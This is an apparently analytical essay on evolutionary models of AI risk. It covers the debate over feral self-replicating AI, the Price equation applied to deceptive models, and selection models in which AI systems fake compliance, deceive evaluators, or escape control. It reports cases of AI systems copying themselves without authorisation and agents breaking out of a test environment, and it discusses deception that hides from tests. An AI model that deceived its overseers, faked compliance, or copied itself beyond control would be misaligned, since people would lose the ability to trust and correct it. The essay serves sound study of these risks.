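Darwin called breeding without a plan "unconscious selection", and in *On the Origin of Species* he used it as an intermediate step between deliberate breeding and natural selection. A market with many buyers may also fall between the two, since buyers think ahead about their own purchases but perhaps not about where all the purchases together are leading.

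Boudry's point about variety also works less well for containment than for convergence, because having many breeders makes it less likely that all AI systems will go wrong in the same way but more likely that somebody will let one escape. If 1,000 independent developers each have a 0.1 per cent chance per year of releasing an AI system that copies itself beyond their control, the chance that at least one of them does so within the year is about 63 per cent.

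Müller and colleagues add that selection continues after a model leaves its developer. A company may select for docility, but a social media platform may then prefer systems that hold people's attention, and criminals may prefer systems that attack well. This later selection could bring "selfish" traits back.

Boudry accepts that such systems may do harm, but he compares them to cigarettes, which tobacco companies designed to be addictive. In his view, the purposes behind the harm are human. Müller and colleagues ask who was controlling whom when people bred cannabis to contain more THC, its main intoxicant. Boudry likens this to saying that poodle genes manipulate people by making poodles fluffy, which he thinks adds nothing to the ordinary explanation that people like fluffy dogs.

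He is right about motives, since nothing in these examples suggests that the AI systems want to spread. But tracing the harm to a company's love of profit only helps a regulator decide whom to fine, and does not make the harmful trait rarer.

### Deception and testing

A breeder can select against aggression only if they notice it. An AI system that understood how people were selecting it might hide its selfishness until the selection was over. Boudry and Friederich think this argument is close to circular, because a system that hides its selfishness must already be selfish. They add that natural selection could have produced this selfishness only if each generation were a little more selfish than the last, without developers ever noticing and selecting against it.

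The circularity objection is effective against the claim that selection alone will produce scheming AI. It does not rule out that AI might scheme to achieve unselfish goals, which instrumental convergence would explain, but Boudry and Friederich deliberately set that argument aside.

Müller and colleagues say that language models already deceive, and that hidden triggers for bad behaviour can persist despite ordinary safety measures. Boudry thinks it is too early to call this deception, because a model trained on human writing will produce the words of a rogue AI when someone puts it in a story about one, just as it will declare its love in a romance. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry adds that deception in biology helps the deceiver survive or reproduce, whereas fooling people has no effect on a deployed model's future propagation. Müller and colleagues answer that deception gives AI systems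 leverage over people whether it evolved or emerged from training.

Müller and colleagues are right that, for someone deciding whether a model is safe, the effect of a false answer matters more than its origin. Boudry's claim about propagation is also in tension with his argument that AI companies respond to deception by retraining their models and selecting against it. If they do, a model's prospects depend partly on whether they catch its deception.

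Testing does not necessarily breed ever better deceivers. Suppose a company tests 1,000 variants, of which 100 are deceptive, and catches 90 of those. The 910 variants that pass include 10 deceivers, so the deceptive share has fallen from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent. Worryingly, the remaining deceivers are the ones this test cannot detect. But the honest variants have passed too, so the deceivers' share will not grow unless deception brings some other advantage, such as impressing customers.

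Rare failures are harder to deal with. Müller and colleagues point out that people will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their outward behaviour, so tests may miss a catastrophic fault that seldom appears. Boudry agrees that this carries some risk, but says that breeders have always judged animals this way. But a widely used AI model has far more opportunities to fail dangerously than any dog has. If a model fails dangerously once in a million uses, 10,000 independent tests have a 99 per cent chance of missing the fault. If people then use the model 100 million times a day, it will fail about 100 times a day.

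### Containing feral AI

Antibiotics kill ordinary bacteria and spare resistant ones, so their widespread use promotes resistance. Müller and colleagues expect attempts to control evolving AI to have the same effect, because control that is less than perfect will select most strongly for the ability to escape it.

This comparison fits feral AI better than AI in a laboratory. Harmless systems pass a laboratory test, so they can keep multiplying alongside any harmful ones that evade it. A campaign to delete every self-copying AI system on the internet leaves only those that evade deletion, and if their descendants inherit that ability, the next campaign will be harder.

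Boudry accepts that control may fail. He thinks some AI systems will probably go feral one day, by accident or through malice, and that people would struggle to eradicate them. He expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins for good. He notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction, and that people would have docile AI systems to help them hunt the feral ones. In his view, feral AI could threaten humanity's existence only if one system improved itself so fast that nobody had time to respond, which he considers very implausible.

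The history of computer viruses is only somewhat reassuring. As Boudry and Friederich themselves observe, most of these viruses copy themselves without varying, so defenders have mainly faced human programmers rather than evolution. Some viruses do alter their own code, but they change far less than an AI system that can redesign itself could. Parasites can also do enormous damage without exterminating their hosts.

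Müller and colleagues ask whether AI is approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry makes a better argument in his reply, which is that the virus that causes COVID-19 came from a lineage with a very long history of selection for spreading in the wild, while AI systems have no such history. A reader of his essay made the related point that feral dogs still wag their tails because they descend from animals that people bred. A newly feral AI system would likewise begin with whatever traits its developers had given it.

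How long it would keep them depends on how fast it evolved. Like Farmer and Belin, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research warns that deliberate redesign could make it evolve much faster than living things do. Boudry and Friederich also think that intelligent feral systems might plan their own evolution, in which case selection would not be blind. But the AI systems would then be doing the planning, and people would benefit only if the systems' goals happened to include them.

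### How close AI is to blind selection

Both sides agree that blind selection among self-copying AI systems would be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich expect that many generations of it could produce systems that seek dominance and aggressively resist being switched off. According to Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), a magazine version of Boudry's reply, both sides also think that the debate about AI risk focuses too much on human-level intelligence. The rabies virus, for example, has no intelligence but manipulates the mammals it infects.

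Both sides want to restrict how AI systems reproduce. Müller and colleagues want complete, centralised human control over reproduction, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild. They differ over how to justify these measures. Müller and colleagues argue that when some experts think society could collapse, the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst. This is a value premise about how to act under uncertainty that does not come from evolutionary biology. Boudry objects that too much caution also harms people, such as the children who went blind for lack of vitamin A while campaigners opposed Golden Rice, a crop modified to provide it. He grants, though, that no benefit would justify risking civilisation if the most worried experts are right.

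Their factual disagreement is about how close AI development is to blind selection. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or did so without authorisation by exploiting security flaws. Boudry says AI has been totally domesticated for its entire existence. Both claims can be true, because evolution requires more than copying. The copies would also have to survive outside human control, find and keep computing power, and pass on differences that affect how well they spread.

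Confinement has already failed, as a reader responding to Boudry's second essay pointed out, citing an incident in which OpenAI agents broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The escape would have begun an evolutionary process only if the agents had left behind copies that kept multiplying. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) argue that regulators need a reproducible way to tell when a deployment has become evolvable enough to require controls on its replication. They propose assessing the whole system of agents around a model, because a model that cannot evolve by itself might be part of a system that can.

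## What the mathematics of selection does and does not predict

In April 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen criticised Hendrycks's paper for lacking a formal model. Evolutionary biology and economics have many such models, he wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, yet Hendrycks had put the probability of doom above 80 per cent without one. Cowen wanted a model in which people copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, at least in the early days, and can offer AI systems contracts that reward good work, as employers do with staff whose interests differ from their own. He doubted that many people want a ruthless assistant, and he thought people might stop investing in AI systems if the systems shirked altogether.

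Hendrycks answers the first point by arguing that competition dictates what people choose, but he makes the argument in words rather than mathematics, so a reader cannot tell how strong the competition has to be. This matters because whether a trait favoured by selection becomes common depends on how large its advantage is and how reliably later systems inherit it.

### Selection and transmission

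The Price equation, named after the population geneticist George Price, splits the change in a trait's average from one generation to the next into two parts:

Change in average z = Cov(w/w̄, z) + E[(w/w̄) × Δz]

Here z is a parent's value for the trait, w is its fitness, w̄ is the population's average fitness, and Δz is the difference between the parent's value and the average value among its offspring. Cov is covariance, which is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to be fitter, and E is the average over all parents.

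The formula's first part is the selection term, and its second is the transmission term, which covers any change in the trait between parent and offspring. The transmission term gives more weight to parents with more offspring, since a change in a line that hardly reproduces hardly affects the average. Rearranging the formula can also separate selection within groups from selection between them, which matters for cooperation.

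Suppose half the models in a population are deceptive. Deceptive models have a fitness of 1.2, perhaps because they impress buyers, and honest ones have a fitness of 1.0. Let z be 1 for a deceptive model and 0 for an honest one, so that the average of z is the deceptive share. For every 100 models in the original population, the next generation has 60 deceptive copies and 50 honest ones. The deceptive share rises from 50 to 54.5 per cent, so the selection term is +4.5 percentage points.

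If developers retrain every copy before releasing it, and this removes the trait from 20 per cent of the deceptive copies, 48 of the 110 copies are still deceptive, or 43.6 per cent. The transmission term is then −10.9 points, which more than cancels the selection term. If this happens in every generation, the deceptive share falls towards zero, even though each deceptive model is still copied more than each honest one. If retraining removes the trait from only 10 per cent of deceptive copies, the share settles at 40 per cent.

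| Deceptive copies that retraining corrects | Deceptive share after one generation | Deceptive share in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 100% |
| 10% | 49.1% | 40% |
| 20% | 43.6% | 0% |

When deceptive models are rare, their number relative to honest ones is multiplied by 1.2 × (1 − the share corrected). The trait dies out if this factor is below 1, which happens once retraining corrects more than a sixth of the copies. So a trait with a 20 per cent advantage can vanish, persist in a minority or take over, depending on the share corrected, which the phrase "selection favours deception" leaves out.

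The decline is also slow. With 20 per cent correction, the deceptive share is still 18 per cent after ten generations and takes 67 generations to fall below 1 per cent. If a generation is a year, this does little to help people using the models now.

Retraining could also make honest models deceptive by accident. If it still corrects 20 per cent of deceptive copies but corrupts 5 per cent of honest ones, the deceptive share settles at about 32 per cent instead of falling to zero. Even if deception brought no advantage, the share would settle at 20 per cent. Most of the deception in this case comes from training, so showing that selection is weak would not show that deception is rare.

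None of these forecasts comes from the Price equation alone. The equation is true by definition, as *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings* (2023) points out, and it can show whether selection is occurring but not how. It applies equally to a population in which honesty spreads. Anyone making a forecast has to supply the fitnesses and the rates of correction and corruption, and assume that they stay the same.

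A developer could measure some of these quantities by testing successive versions of a model for a trait, counting how many later systems descend from each version, and comparing each parent with its offspring. The developer would have difficulty counting copies made by outsiders and detecting deceptive models that pass the test.

### Why fitness need not rise

Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection seems to predict more than the Price equation does. Fisher, a statistician and geneticist, stated in 1930 that fitness increases at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness. Because variance is never negative, the theorem seems to imply that selection must always produce fitter populations. Applied to AI, this would mean that competition steadily produces systems that are better at spreading.

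*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) derives a version of the theorem by using fitness itself as the trait in the Price equation. The selection term becomes the variance in fitness divided by average fitness. If offspring are exactly like their parents, the transmission term is zero and average fitness cannot fall. In the example above, average fitness starts at 1.1, and selection alone raises it to 1.109. With retraining that corrects 20 per cent of deceptive copies, it instead falls to 1.087.

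Fisher's result still holds in such cases, but *Natural selection maximizes Fisher information* (2009) explains that Fisher counted only the change due to selection and attributed the rest to the environment. The rest can be large. For example, if every company's model improves equally at attracting customers, none of them gains any. *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (2021) concludes that variance in fitness causes change, though not necessarily progress.

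Selection cannot keep the fittest type when harmful mutations are too frequent relative to that type's advantage. The chemist Manfred Eigen found this threshold, and *Genomic mutation rates that neutralize adaptive evolution and natural selection* (2012) restates it. The one-sixth limit in the retraining example is a simple threshold of the same kind.

A related effect, "survival of the flattest", can let a less fit type win because its offspring are more robust. Suppose one AI design has a fitness of 1.5, but half its modified copies stop working. A rival has a fitness of 1.1, but 95 per cent of its modified copies still work. The first design's working population shrinks by 25 per cent per generation while the second's grows by 4.5 per cent, so the second wins. Harris notes that experiments with viruses have confirmed the effect.

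### AI systems that design their successors

In DNA, a later mutation can undo an earlier one, but an AI system that designs its own successor might change nearly everything at once. Harris therefore replaces the biologist's population of similar genotypes with an endless branching tree. Each point on the tree is a program, and its branches lead to the programs it might design. The number of programs that could fit in one terabyte of memory has more than two trillion digits, so he assumes that evolution never returns to an earlier point.

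In Harris's model, programs determine which successors they propose, and people determine fitness by deciding how much computing power each program's descendants receive. This is closer to Boudry and Friederich's breeders than to blind selection, but it doesn't guarantee improvement. If every program designs just one successor, slightly less fit than itself, fitness falls forever because people never have more than one type to choose from. In the Price equation, the selection term is then zero and the transmission term is always negative.

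A program's long-run success depends on its lineage exponent, the average factor by which its line of descendants multiplies per generation. The average is a geometric mean because growth compounds. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 but all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After five generations, A's line has grown from 1 unit to 3, and B's has grown to 16. Their lineage exponents are 1 and 2. A developer who funded only the program with the best immediate results would have chosen A, even though B's line grows larger.

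Harris proves that a line with a higher exponent than all its rivals together eventually takes over. He also proves that a descendant's exponent cannot exceed its ancestor's, because the ancestor's line includes the descendant's. So evolution works by discarding branches that have lost the original program's potential.

To guarantee that fitness rises, Harris adds a condition he calls locking. Every program must have at least a fixed chance, say 5 per cent, of producing a copy that will only produce exact copies of itself. Suppose a program with a fitness of 2 designs successors with a fitness of 1, but 5 per cent of its offspring are locked copies. The locked copies double every generation while the number of other programs stays constant, and by the tenth generation the locked copies make up 96 per cent of the population. Harris proves that if fitness has an upper limit, locking makes average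 fitness approach the highest fitness of any reachable program.

A weaker condition, that each program has some chance of producing a successor at least as fit as itself, sets a lower bound on long-run growth but allows average fitness to keep fluctuating. If fitness has no upper limit, useless programs can keep appearing in large proportions even with locking.

Companies do something like locking when they keep an old model and return to it after a bad update. But the theorem also requires the locked copy to keep its fitness, and in a market, an unchanged model usually loses customers as better ones appear. The theorem is therefore most relevant to a closed research system in which programs always face the same tasks. In such a system, researchers could measure how often a program's successors equal it and whether old versions keep their scores.

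Harris next assumes that fitness is the sum of two independently inherited contributions, one from genuine capability and one from deceiving the people who allocate computing power. With locking and a limit on fitness, evolution then maximises both. If capability can contribute at most 5 and deception at most 2, the highest possible fitness is 7, and only a program with the maximum of both can reach it.

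This result depends heavily on the word "sum". If evaluators caught deception often enough that it reduced a program's funding, the fittest programs would be honest. If being deceptive made a program less capable, the outcome would depend on which effect was larger. Harris has shown that selecting for capability does not by itself remove deception, but not that deception increases a program's funding, which depends on how evaluators respond to it. They could test this by giving equally capable systems different opportunities to mislead them and checking which ones they fund.

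Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on well-defined tasks instead of by human judgement. This would remove the incentive to deceive people, but not the incentive for reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. If a single bad program could cause a catastrophe, having almost all the others near their best would also offer little protection.

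He acknowledges that the programs in the model do not communicate, form coalitions or respond to people's behaviour, and that they cannot merge or reuse parts of one another, although AI companies often borrow from each other.

### When the test is wrong

Selection favours deception when tests of a model's behaviour fail to track its real effects. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) varied how closely the two matched. Each simulated model held "beliefs", each with a score on an alignment test and a separate value for how much good it did. Models with better test scores had more offspring. Eicher called a belief deceptive if it scored well but did harm, regardless of intent.

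When scores were unrelated to real value, deceptive beliefs rose from 25 to about 35 per cent of the total. Fewer survived as scores tracked value more closely, and none did when the match was perfect. Making scores count for more in reproduction mostly made the population settle faster and hardly changed the deceptive share. This suggests that a test's accuracy matters more than how much depends on the result.

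In more complex versions, improving the test's accuracy reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points, but the models' test scores also fell. Changing the questions to target common deceptive beliefs, without improving accuracy, slightly reduced the good the models did. Combining better accuracy, new questions and mutation worked best, reducing the deceptive share by 8.7 points without lowering scores.

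Eicher's simulation assumes that only the test penalises harmful beliefs. In reality, harm can lead to lawsuits, lost customers and recalls. Adding these would favour honest models, at least where people could trace the harm to its source. The most useful measurement would be the correlation between a model's test results and its record in use.

Selection also need not be the main way a population adapts. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares three ways a population could adjust to a changed environment. At the start, only one individual in 10,000 had the best behaviour. With selection alone, the population took about 145 generations to eliminate 99 per cent of its disadvantage. When individuals could learn and pass on what they had learned, it took 22 generations. When they could also generate and test a new variant of themselves in each generation, it took about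 6.

Selection was slow because a rare type needed time to multiply. Inherited learning belongs in the transmission term of the Price equation, so in AI that term could be large and, unlike random mutation, have a direction. Much then depends on the learning's target. When Lo and Zhao gave their systems the wrong target, the systems approached it as fast as they had approached the right one, and testing more variants got them there sooner.

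In that case selection eventually corrected the population, because the few individuals with the best behaviour kept outgrowing the rest. Selection can therefore undo a bad evaluation as well as exploit one. But Lo and Zhao assume that the intended behaviour is also the behaviour that reproduces best. If the market copies behaviour that people don't want, selection would move systems away from the intended behaviour.

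### Helping people as insurance

Cowen asked for a model in which people's choices affect AI reproduction. The fullest answer is Lo and Zhao's *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (November 2026). Lo and Zhao take up Butler's idea that machines would treat people kindly because they depended on them, and ask when such kindness would survive competition.

In this model, each AI lineage consists of many copies that share weights and infrastructure. A copy acts in an aligned way if it spends a fraction of its resources on a service to people, and in a self-directed way if it puts everything into its own replication. Both terms refer only to behaviour. Self-directed copies multiply faster in a normal generation, but occasionally a shared failure hits the whole lineage and its copies need someone to restore them. If people prefer to restore aligned copies, alignment works as insurance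 against these failures.

Because growth compounds, a lineage can do better in the long run by giving up some average growth to reduce its risk. A lineage that multiplies quickly for fifty generations and then loses every copy has no descendants, however fast it grew on average. Selection in this model therefore favours the lineage with the highest average logarithm of growth, and that lineage may mix aligned and self-directed behaviour.

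If people offer no rewards in normal times, the aligned share that selection favours is

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(a/h)/(2s − 1),

or zero if the formula gives a negative number and 1 if it gives more than 1. Here p is the chance of a shared failure in each generation, and c is the fraction of resources that alignment costs. People restore an aligned copy with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, where s is above one half. The last term compares a, the lineage's ability to restore itself, with h, the restoration people provide.

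Suppose failures occur in 2 per cent of generations and alignment uses 10 per cent of a copy's resources. If people never misdirect their help and the lineage cannot restore itself, selection favours aligned behaviour 20 per cent of the time. If people's accuracy in directing help, s, is 0.9, this falls to about 8 per cent, because some self-directed copies receive help without giving up those resources. It falls to zero if s is below about 0.86. It is also zero, whatever the value of s, once the lineage's capacity to restore itself reaches about a fifth of what people offer.

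So dependence on people is not enough to make AI helpful. If people restore all copies alike, a helpful copy gives something up and gets nothing extra in return. It may make humanity richer and better able to maintain computers, but its selfish rivals benefit from that too. Butler's argument also requires that people can tell helpful copies from the rest and will treat the helpful ones better.

AI systems may also come to depend less on people. A lineage could spend resources on its own means of recovery, and if these became more productive than earning human help, selection would favor them instead and alignment would drop to zero. Even without new technology, a growing AI population might have to share a fixed amount of human help among more copies. People also have to put effort into telling good systems from bad. If everybody benefits from the result, people who leave the work to others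 do better than those who do it, and the practice may die out. Lo and Zhao treat this as natural selection between two types of people, but a government could instead pay inspectors out of taxes.

The insurance argument requires copies in the same lineage to behave differently. If they all act alike in each generation, the lineage cannot mix the two behaviours, and selection favours either full alignment or none. In the example with perfectly directed help, selection then favours full alignment only if the lineage's ability to restore itself is below about 0.6 per cent of what people offer, rather than below 20 per cent. This is a serious limitation because copies of one model share their weights and may well act alike.

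Ordinary rewards are more promising. Lo and Zhao show that selection favours full alignment if people also reward aligned systems in normal times and the reward, after allowing for mistakes, makes up for the output lost to alignment. If alignment reduces output by 10 per cent and s is 0.9, a reward worth 12.5 per cent of a copy's normal output is enough. This supports Cowen's hunch that customers who pay for good behaviour can get it if they can recognise it.

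### Penalties and faked compliance

People can also block the replication of systems that behave badly. Lo and Zhao compare four types of system under such a policy: those that are self-directed, those that comply, those that only appear to comply, and those that escape control by copying themselves elsewhere. In their example, complying reduces growth by 10 per cent, faking compliance by 15 per cent and escaping by 20 per cent. Inspectors misjudge 10 per cent each of the self-directed and compliant systems, and they never detect the fakers. The penalty is the fraction of its offspring that a condemned system loses.

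| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Faking | Escaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | **0.910** | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | **0.873** | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | **0.850** | 0.800 |

The numbers show growth relative to a self-directed system that nobody penalises, with the fastest-growing type in bold. Genuinely compliant systems grow fastest only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. Below that range selfish systems still grow fastest, and above it fakers do, because they avoid the penalty entirely while inspectors misjudge and penalise some compliant systems.

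The upper limit on the penalty exists because the inspectors wrongly condemn some honest systems but never catch fakers, so it is not an argument for lenient regulation of AI. If they caught fakers as often as they condemned honest systems, compliance would beat faking at every penalty, because complying costs less. Halving the error rate to 5 per cent would also remove the upper limit in this example. But if faking cost less than complying, no penalty would make compliance win. An auditor could estimate these numbers by planting systems with known faults among good ones and recording which ones the inspectors condemn.

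If people make AI systems compliant by penalising and rewarding them, the compliance may not last after they stop. Suppose fully compliant systems then leave 5 per cent fewer successors per generation than self-directed ones, and 50 AI generations pass in one human generation. The ratio of compliant to self-directed systems would fall to about 8 per cent of its starting value within that human generation.

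### How much alignment people would need

Even a stable share of aligned AI activity may be too small for humanity to survive. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned activity helps the human population grow, that self-directed activity makes it shrink, and that both effects strengthen as AI becomes more abundant. If these effects have no upper limit and an aligned act does twice as much good as a self-directed act does harm, at least a third of AI activity must be aligned for people to survive in the long run. In the earlier example, selection favoured an aligned share of at most 20 per cent. Humanity would therefore die out, even with some AI activity still aligned, if AI could grow faster than the human population without human help.

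If AI could not recover from failures without people, the AI population would shrink along with the human population, and AI's harmful influence would weaken before people disappeared. Lo and Zhao prove that the human population cannot shrink to zero in this case. AI's dependence on people therefore offers them some protection even when it produces too little alignment.

Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations of values from ranges they considered illustrative, to see how often selection would favour enough alignment. Without rewards in normal times, only 2.4 per cent of the combinations met the requirement, even assuming that AI could not restore itself. With a reward worth 20 per cent of a copy's output, 36.4 per cent did. These percentages are not probabilities of survival, because nobody knows how likely each combination is. Researchers could estimate the cost of alignment or the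 accuracy of inspectors, but Lo and Zhao concede that there is no record of shared failures from which to estimate their frequency. The effect of AI activity on human population growth is at least as uncertain, and the required share depends directly on it.

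## Cooperation and the level at which selection acts

The programs in Harris's model succeed or fail without helping one another, whereas living things often help others, sometimes by giving up their lives. In one of Hendrycks's examples, about one cell in ten in a chain of filamentous bacteria kills itself to supply the others with nitrogen. If selection always favoured selfish behaviour, no bacterium would do this. Kin selection explains such sacrifices by the fact that the help goes to relatives, and multilevel selection explains them by competition between groups as well as within them. Hendrycks thinks that among AI systems, both mechanisms would work against people.

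### Hamilton's rule

In the 1960s the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when selection favours a gene that makes its bearer help others at its own expense. The condition, now known as Hamilton's rule, is

rb > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness. Full siblings have a relatedness of 0.5. A gene for giving up one offspring so that a sibling can have three more will spread, since 0.5 × 3 is more than 1. It will not spread if the sibling gains only 1.5.

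Relatedness (r) here means how much more likely the recipient is to carry the same gene than an average member of the population. It usually comes from family ties, but anything that brings helpers together will raise it. The rule can therefore apply to AI systems, which have no families in the ordinary sense.

Hendrycks states Hamilton's rule backwards. He writes that kin selection "only happens when the cost-benefit ratio is greater than relatedness", but the rule (rb > c) requires relatedness, r, to be greater than the ratio of cost to benefit, c/b. If relatedness between people and AI systems is zero, his wording implies that kin selection favours any costly help AI systems give us, which is the opposite of his conclusion. The sentence is still wrong if "cost-benefit ratio" means benefit divided by cost, because that ratio has to exceed 1/r, not r.

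The slip does not weaken Hendrycks's argument. When r is zero, rb is also zero and cannot exceed any cost, so he is right that kin selection will not make AI systems kind to people.

### Two companies

Suppose two companies each run 100 AI agents. Some agents, the cooperators, share useful code with all their colleagues, and the rest keep theirs to themselves. Company A has 80 cooperators and Company B has 20. An agent's offspring are the copies its company makes of it for the next generation. A non-cooperator averages 1 + 2 × (the fraction of cooperators in its company) offspring, and a cooperator averages 0.3 fewer than that because sharing takes time.

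| | Cooperators at first | Offspring of cooperators | Offspring of others | Cooperators afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 80% | 184 | 52 | 78.0% |
| Company B | 20% | 22 | 112 | 16.4% |
| Both together | 50% | 206 | 164 | 55.7% |

The share of cooperators falls within each company, because an agent that doesn't share its code gets the same help without giving anything up. Their share across both companies still rises, because the company with more cooperators grows faster. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

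The Price equation can separate the two effects:

Change in cooperators' share = Cov(W, P)/w̄ + E[W × ΔP]/w̄

W is the average number of offspring per agent in a company, P is the company's share of cooperators, and w̄ is the average of W across both companies. W is 2.36 in Company A and 1.34 in Company B, so w̄ is 1.85.

- Between groups: each company differs from the average by 0.51 in W and by 0.3 in P, and the company with the higher W also has the higher P. The covariance is 0.51 × 0.3 = 0.153. Dividing by 1.85 gives +8.3 percentage points.
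- Within groups: W × ΔP is −0.048 in each company. Dividing by 1.85 gives −2.6 points.

The sum equals the observed rise of 5.7 points. Hamilton's rule also predicts that cooperation should spread. Each cooperator gives up 0.3 offspring and provides 2 across the whole company. Relatedness is the fraction of the variation in cooperation that lies between companies, which is 0.09/0.25, or 0.36. Relatedness times benefit (rb) is therefore 0.72, which is more than the 0.3 each cooperator gives up.

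This success is temporary if the companies continue unchanged. Company A soon has nearly all the agents, and the share of cooperators within it is still shrinking. Under the same rules, the overall share of cooperators peaks at about 66 per cent after four generations, drops below half after eleven and then falls towards zero.

Cooperation lasts only if new groups keep forming in a way that puts cooperators together. If all the agents were pooled and randomly divided into groups of a hundred, r would be only about 0.01 and rb about 0.02, which is too low for cooperation to last. When half of all agents cooperate, two companies with 70 and 30 per cent cooperators differ just enough for cooperation to gain (rb = 0.32), while two with 65 and 35 per cent are too similar (rb = 0.18). The differences could stay large if each new company started with copies of a few agents from a successful one,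 since some would by chance start with only cooperators.

### Breeding hens by the cage

Hens that live together peck one another, sometimes to death, and farmers often trim their beaks to limit the damage. According to *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science*, the most productive hens in a coop are also the most aggressive, so a farmer who breeds from them may get fewer eggs.

The geneticist William Muir tried selecting whole cages of hens instead. In an experiment that began in 1982, he housed the daughters of each cock together and kept or rejected each family as a group (*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Muir 1996). The cages held nine birds, according to *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*. An unselected control line lived in single-bird cages.

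Between the second and sixth generations, annual mortality in the shared cages fell from 68 to 8.8 per cent. That was about the same as the 9.1 per cent among the control hens, which had no cage mates to peck them. Annual egg production rose from 91 to 237 per hen housed. Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation.

Muir, Cheng and Croney (2014), in *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding*, describe a later comparison with the commercial line from which the experimental birds came. Its breeders had gone on choosing hens by their individual output in single-bird cages. The researchers put hens of each line in 12-bird cages, with untrimmed beaks and full light:

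| Line | How breeders chose the parents | Mortality at 58 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial | By individual output | 89% |
| Control | At random | 54% |
| Group-selected | By whole cages | 20% |

In single-bird cages, the commercial hens laid the most eggs. In 12-bird cages, the group-selected hens did.

The commercial line had its own breeding programme outside the experiment, so the comparison doesn't cleanly test individual against group selection. Farmers also trim beaks and dim the lights, so 89 per cent is far worse than they would normally see. Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013) later isolated the effect of cage mates better in *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail*. They bred two lines for weight, using the same stock, cage size, feed and selection formula. One line lived in family groups of 16, and the other in groups of 16 from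 different families. Weight rose by 1.30 grams per round of selection in the family groups and by 0.13 grams in the mixed ones. Mortality was 6.6 per cent in the family groups and 8.5 per cent in the mixed ones.

The formula used information from a bird's relatives to estimate its value for breeding. In the family cages, a bully harmed its own relatives and so lowered its family's rating, while in the mixed cages it harmed birds from other families.

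An AI developer who tests agents one at a time and keeps the top scorers selects much as the commercial hen breeders did. Such a test might favour an agent that takes all the computing power it can get, which does no harm until the agent works alongside others. Testing whole teams would expose the problem.

### Rival theories or equivalent accounting

Because Muir's cages held half-sisters, both kin selection and group selection can explain his results. Biologists have argued for decades about whether these are really different explanations.

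Before the mid-1960s, some biologists explained behaviour by appealing to the "good of the group", as *Ronald Fisher and group selection* recounts. They suggested, for example, that a species might breed less in anticipation of a food shortage. The American biologist George Williams attacked such explanations in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966). An animal that breeds less for the good of the group tends to leave fewer offspring than a neighbour that doesn't, and the cooperators inside each company are at the same disadvantage.

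The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson defended a more careful version of group selection in *Unto Others* (1998). They regarded kin selection as a special case of group selection, since families are groups. They also objected to averaging each type's success over all groups and calling the result individual selection. In the example of the two companies, an agent in either company does better by keeping its code to itself, but across both companies cooperators have 2.06 offspring on average and the others have 1.64. Someone who saw only those averages might wrongly conclude that cooperating benefits the individual.

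Stuart West and colleagues replied that the modern theory of group selection is mathematically equivalent to inclusive fitness, which counts an individual's effects on others' reproduction, weighted by relatedness, along with the effect on its own. They found inclusive fitness easier to use and less confusing. The example of the two companies supports the equivalence. Multiplying rb − c by the variance in cooperation and dividing by average fitness gives 0.42 × 0.25/1.85, the same 5.7 points.

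The theories are also hard to separate by experiment. The biologist Michael Wade formed groups of flour beetles at random and selected whole groups for larger or smaller populations. Selecting groups worked in both directions, whereas selecting individuals did not. The result shows that group selection does not require a breeder to assemble families. But beetles that breed in a small group soon become relatives, so inclusive fitness can also explain the result.

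The philosopher Samir Okasha, in *Evolution and the Levels of Selection* (2006), examined whether the mathematics is enough to establish causation. Suppose that companies copy fast agents more than slow ones, that no agent affects any other, and that one company happens to have more fast agents. That company will grow faster, so the Price equation will have a positive between-group term, even though being in a group has made no difference to any agent. Another method, contextual analysis, tests whether an agent's group affects its success after accounting for the agent's own traits, and it finds no group selection in this case.

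Anyone forecasting how AI will evolve can use either kind of accounting. Both require estimates of what cooperators give up, what benefit they provide, and how much of that benefit goes to other cooperators rather than free riders. The cause matters more to someone choosing a remedy, because rewarding whole teams will not help if a team succeeds only because its members are fast.

### What counts as a group of AI systems

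The most obvious group is the copies of one model. If copies deal mainly with each other, their relatedness is close to 1 for any trait stored in their weights. Hamilton's rule then reduces to b > c, so selection would favour copies that shut themselves down whenever this helped another copy more than it harmed them. But relatedness can differ from trait to trait. Two firms might use the same model to negotiate with each other and instruct each copy to concede nothing. The copies share their weights, but their behaviour in that negotiation comes from their instructions. A model that helps everybody who asks will also help copies of rival models, which lowers relatedness.

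The agents that work for one company are another possible group. They resemble Muir's hens only if someone keeps or replaces them as a team. A manager who replaces whichever agent resolves the fewest customer complaints each month may end up with agents that grab the easy complaints. A client who renews or cancels the contract for the whole team creates selection pressure for cooperation instead.

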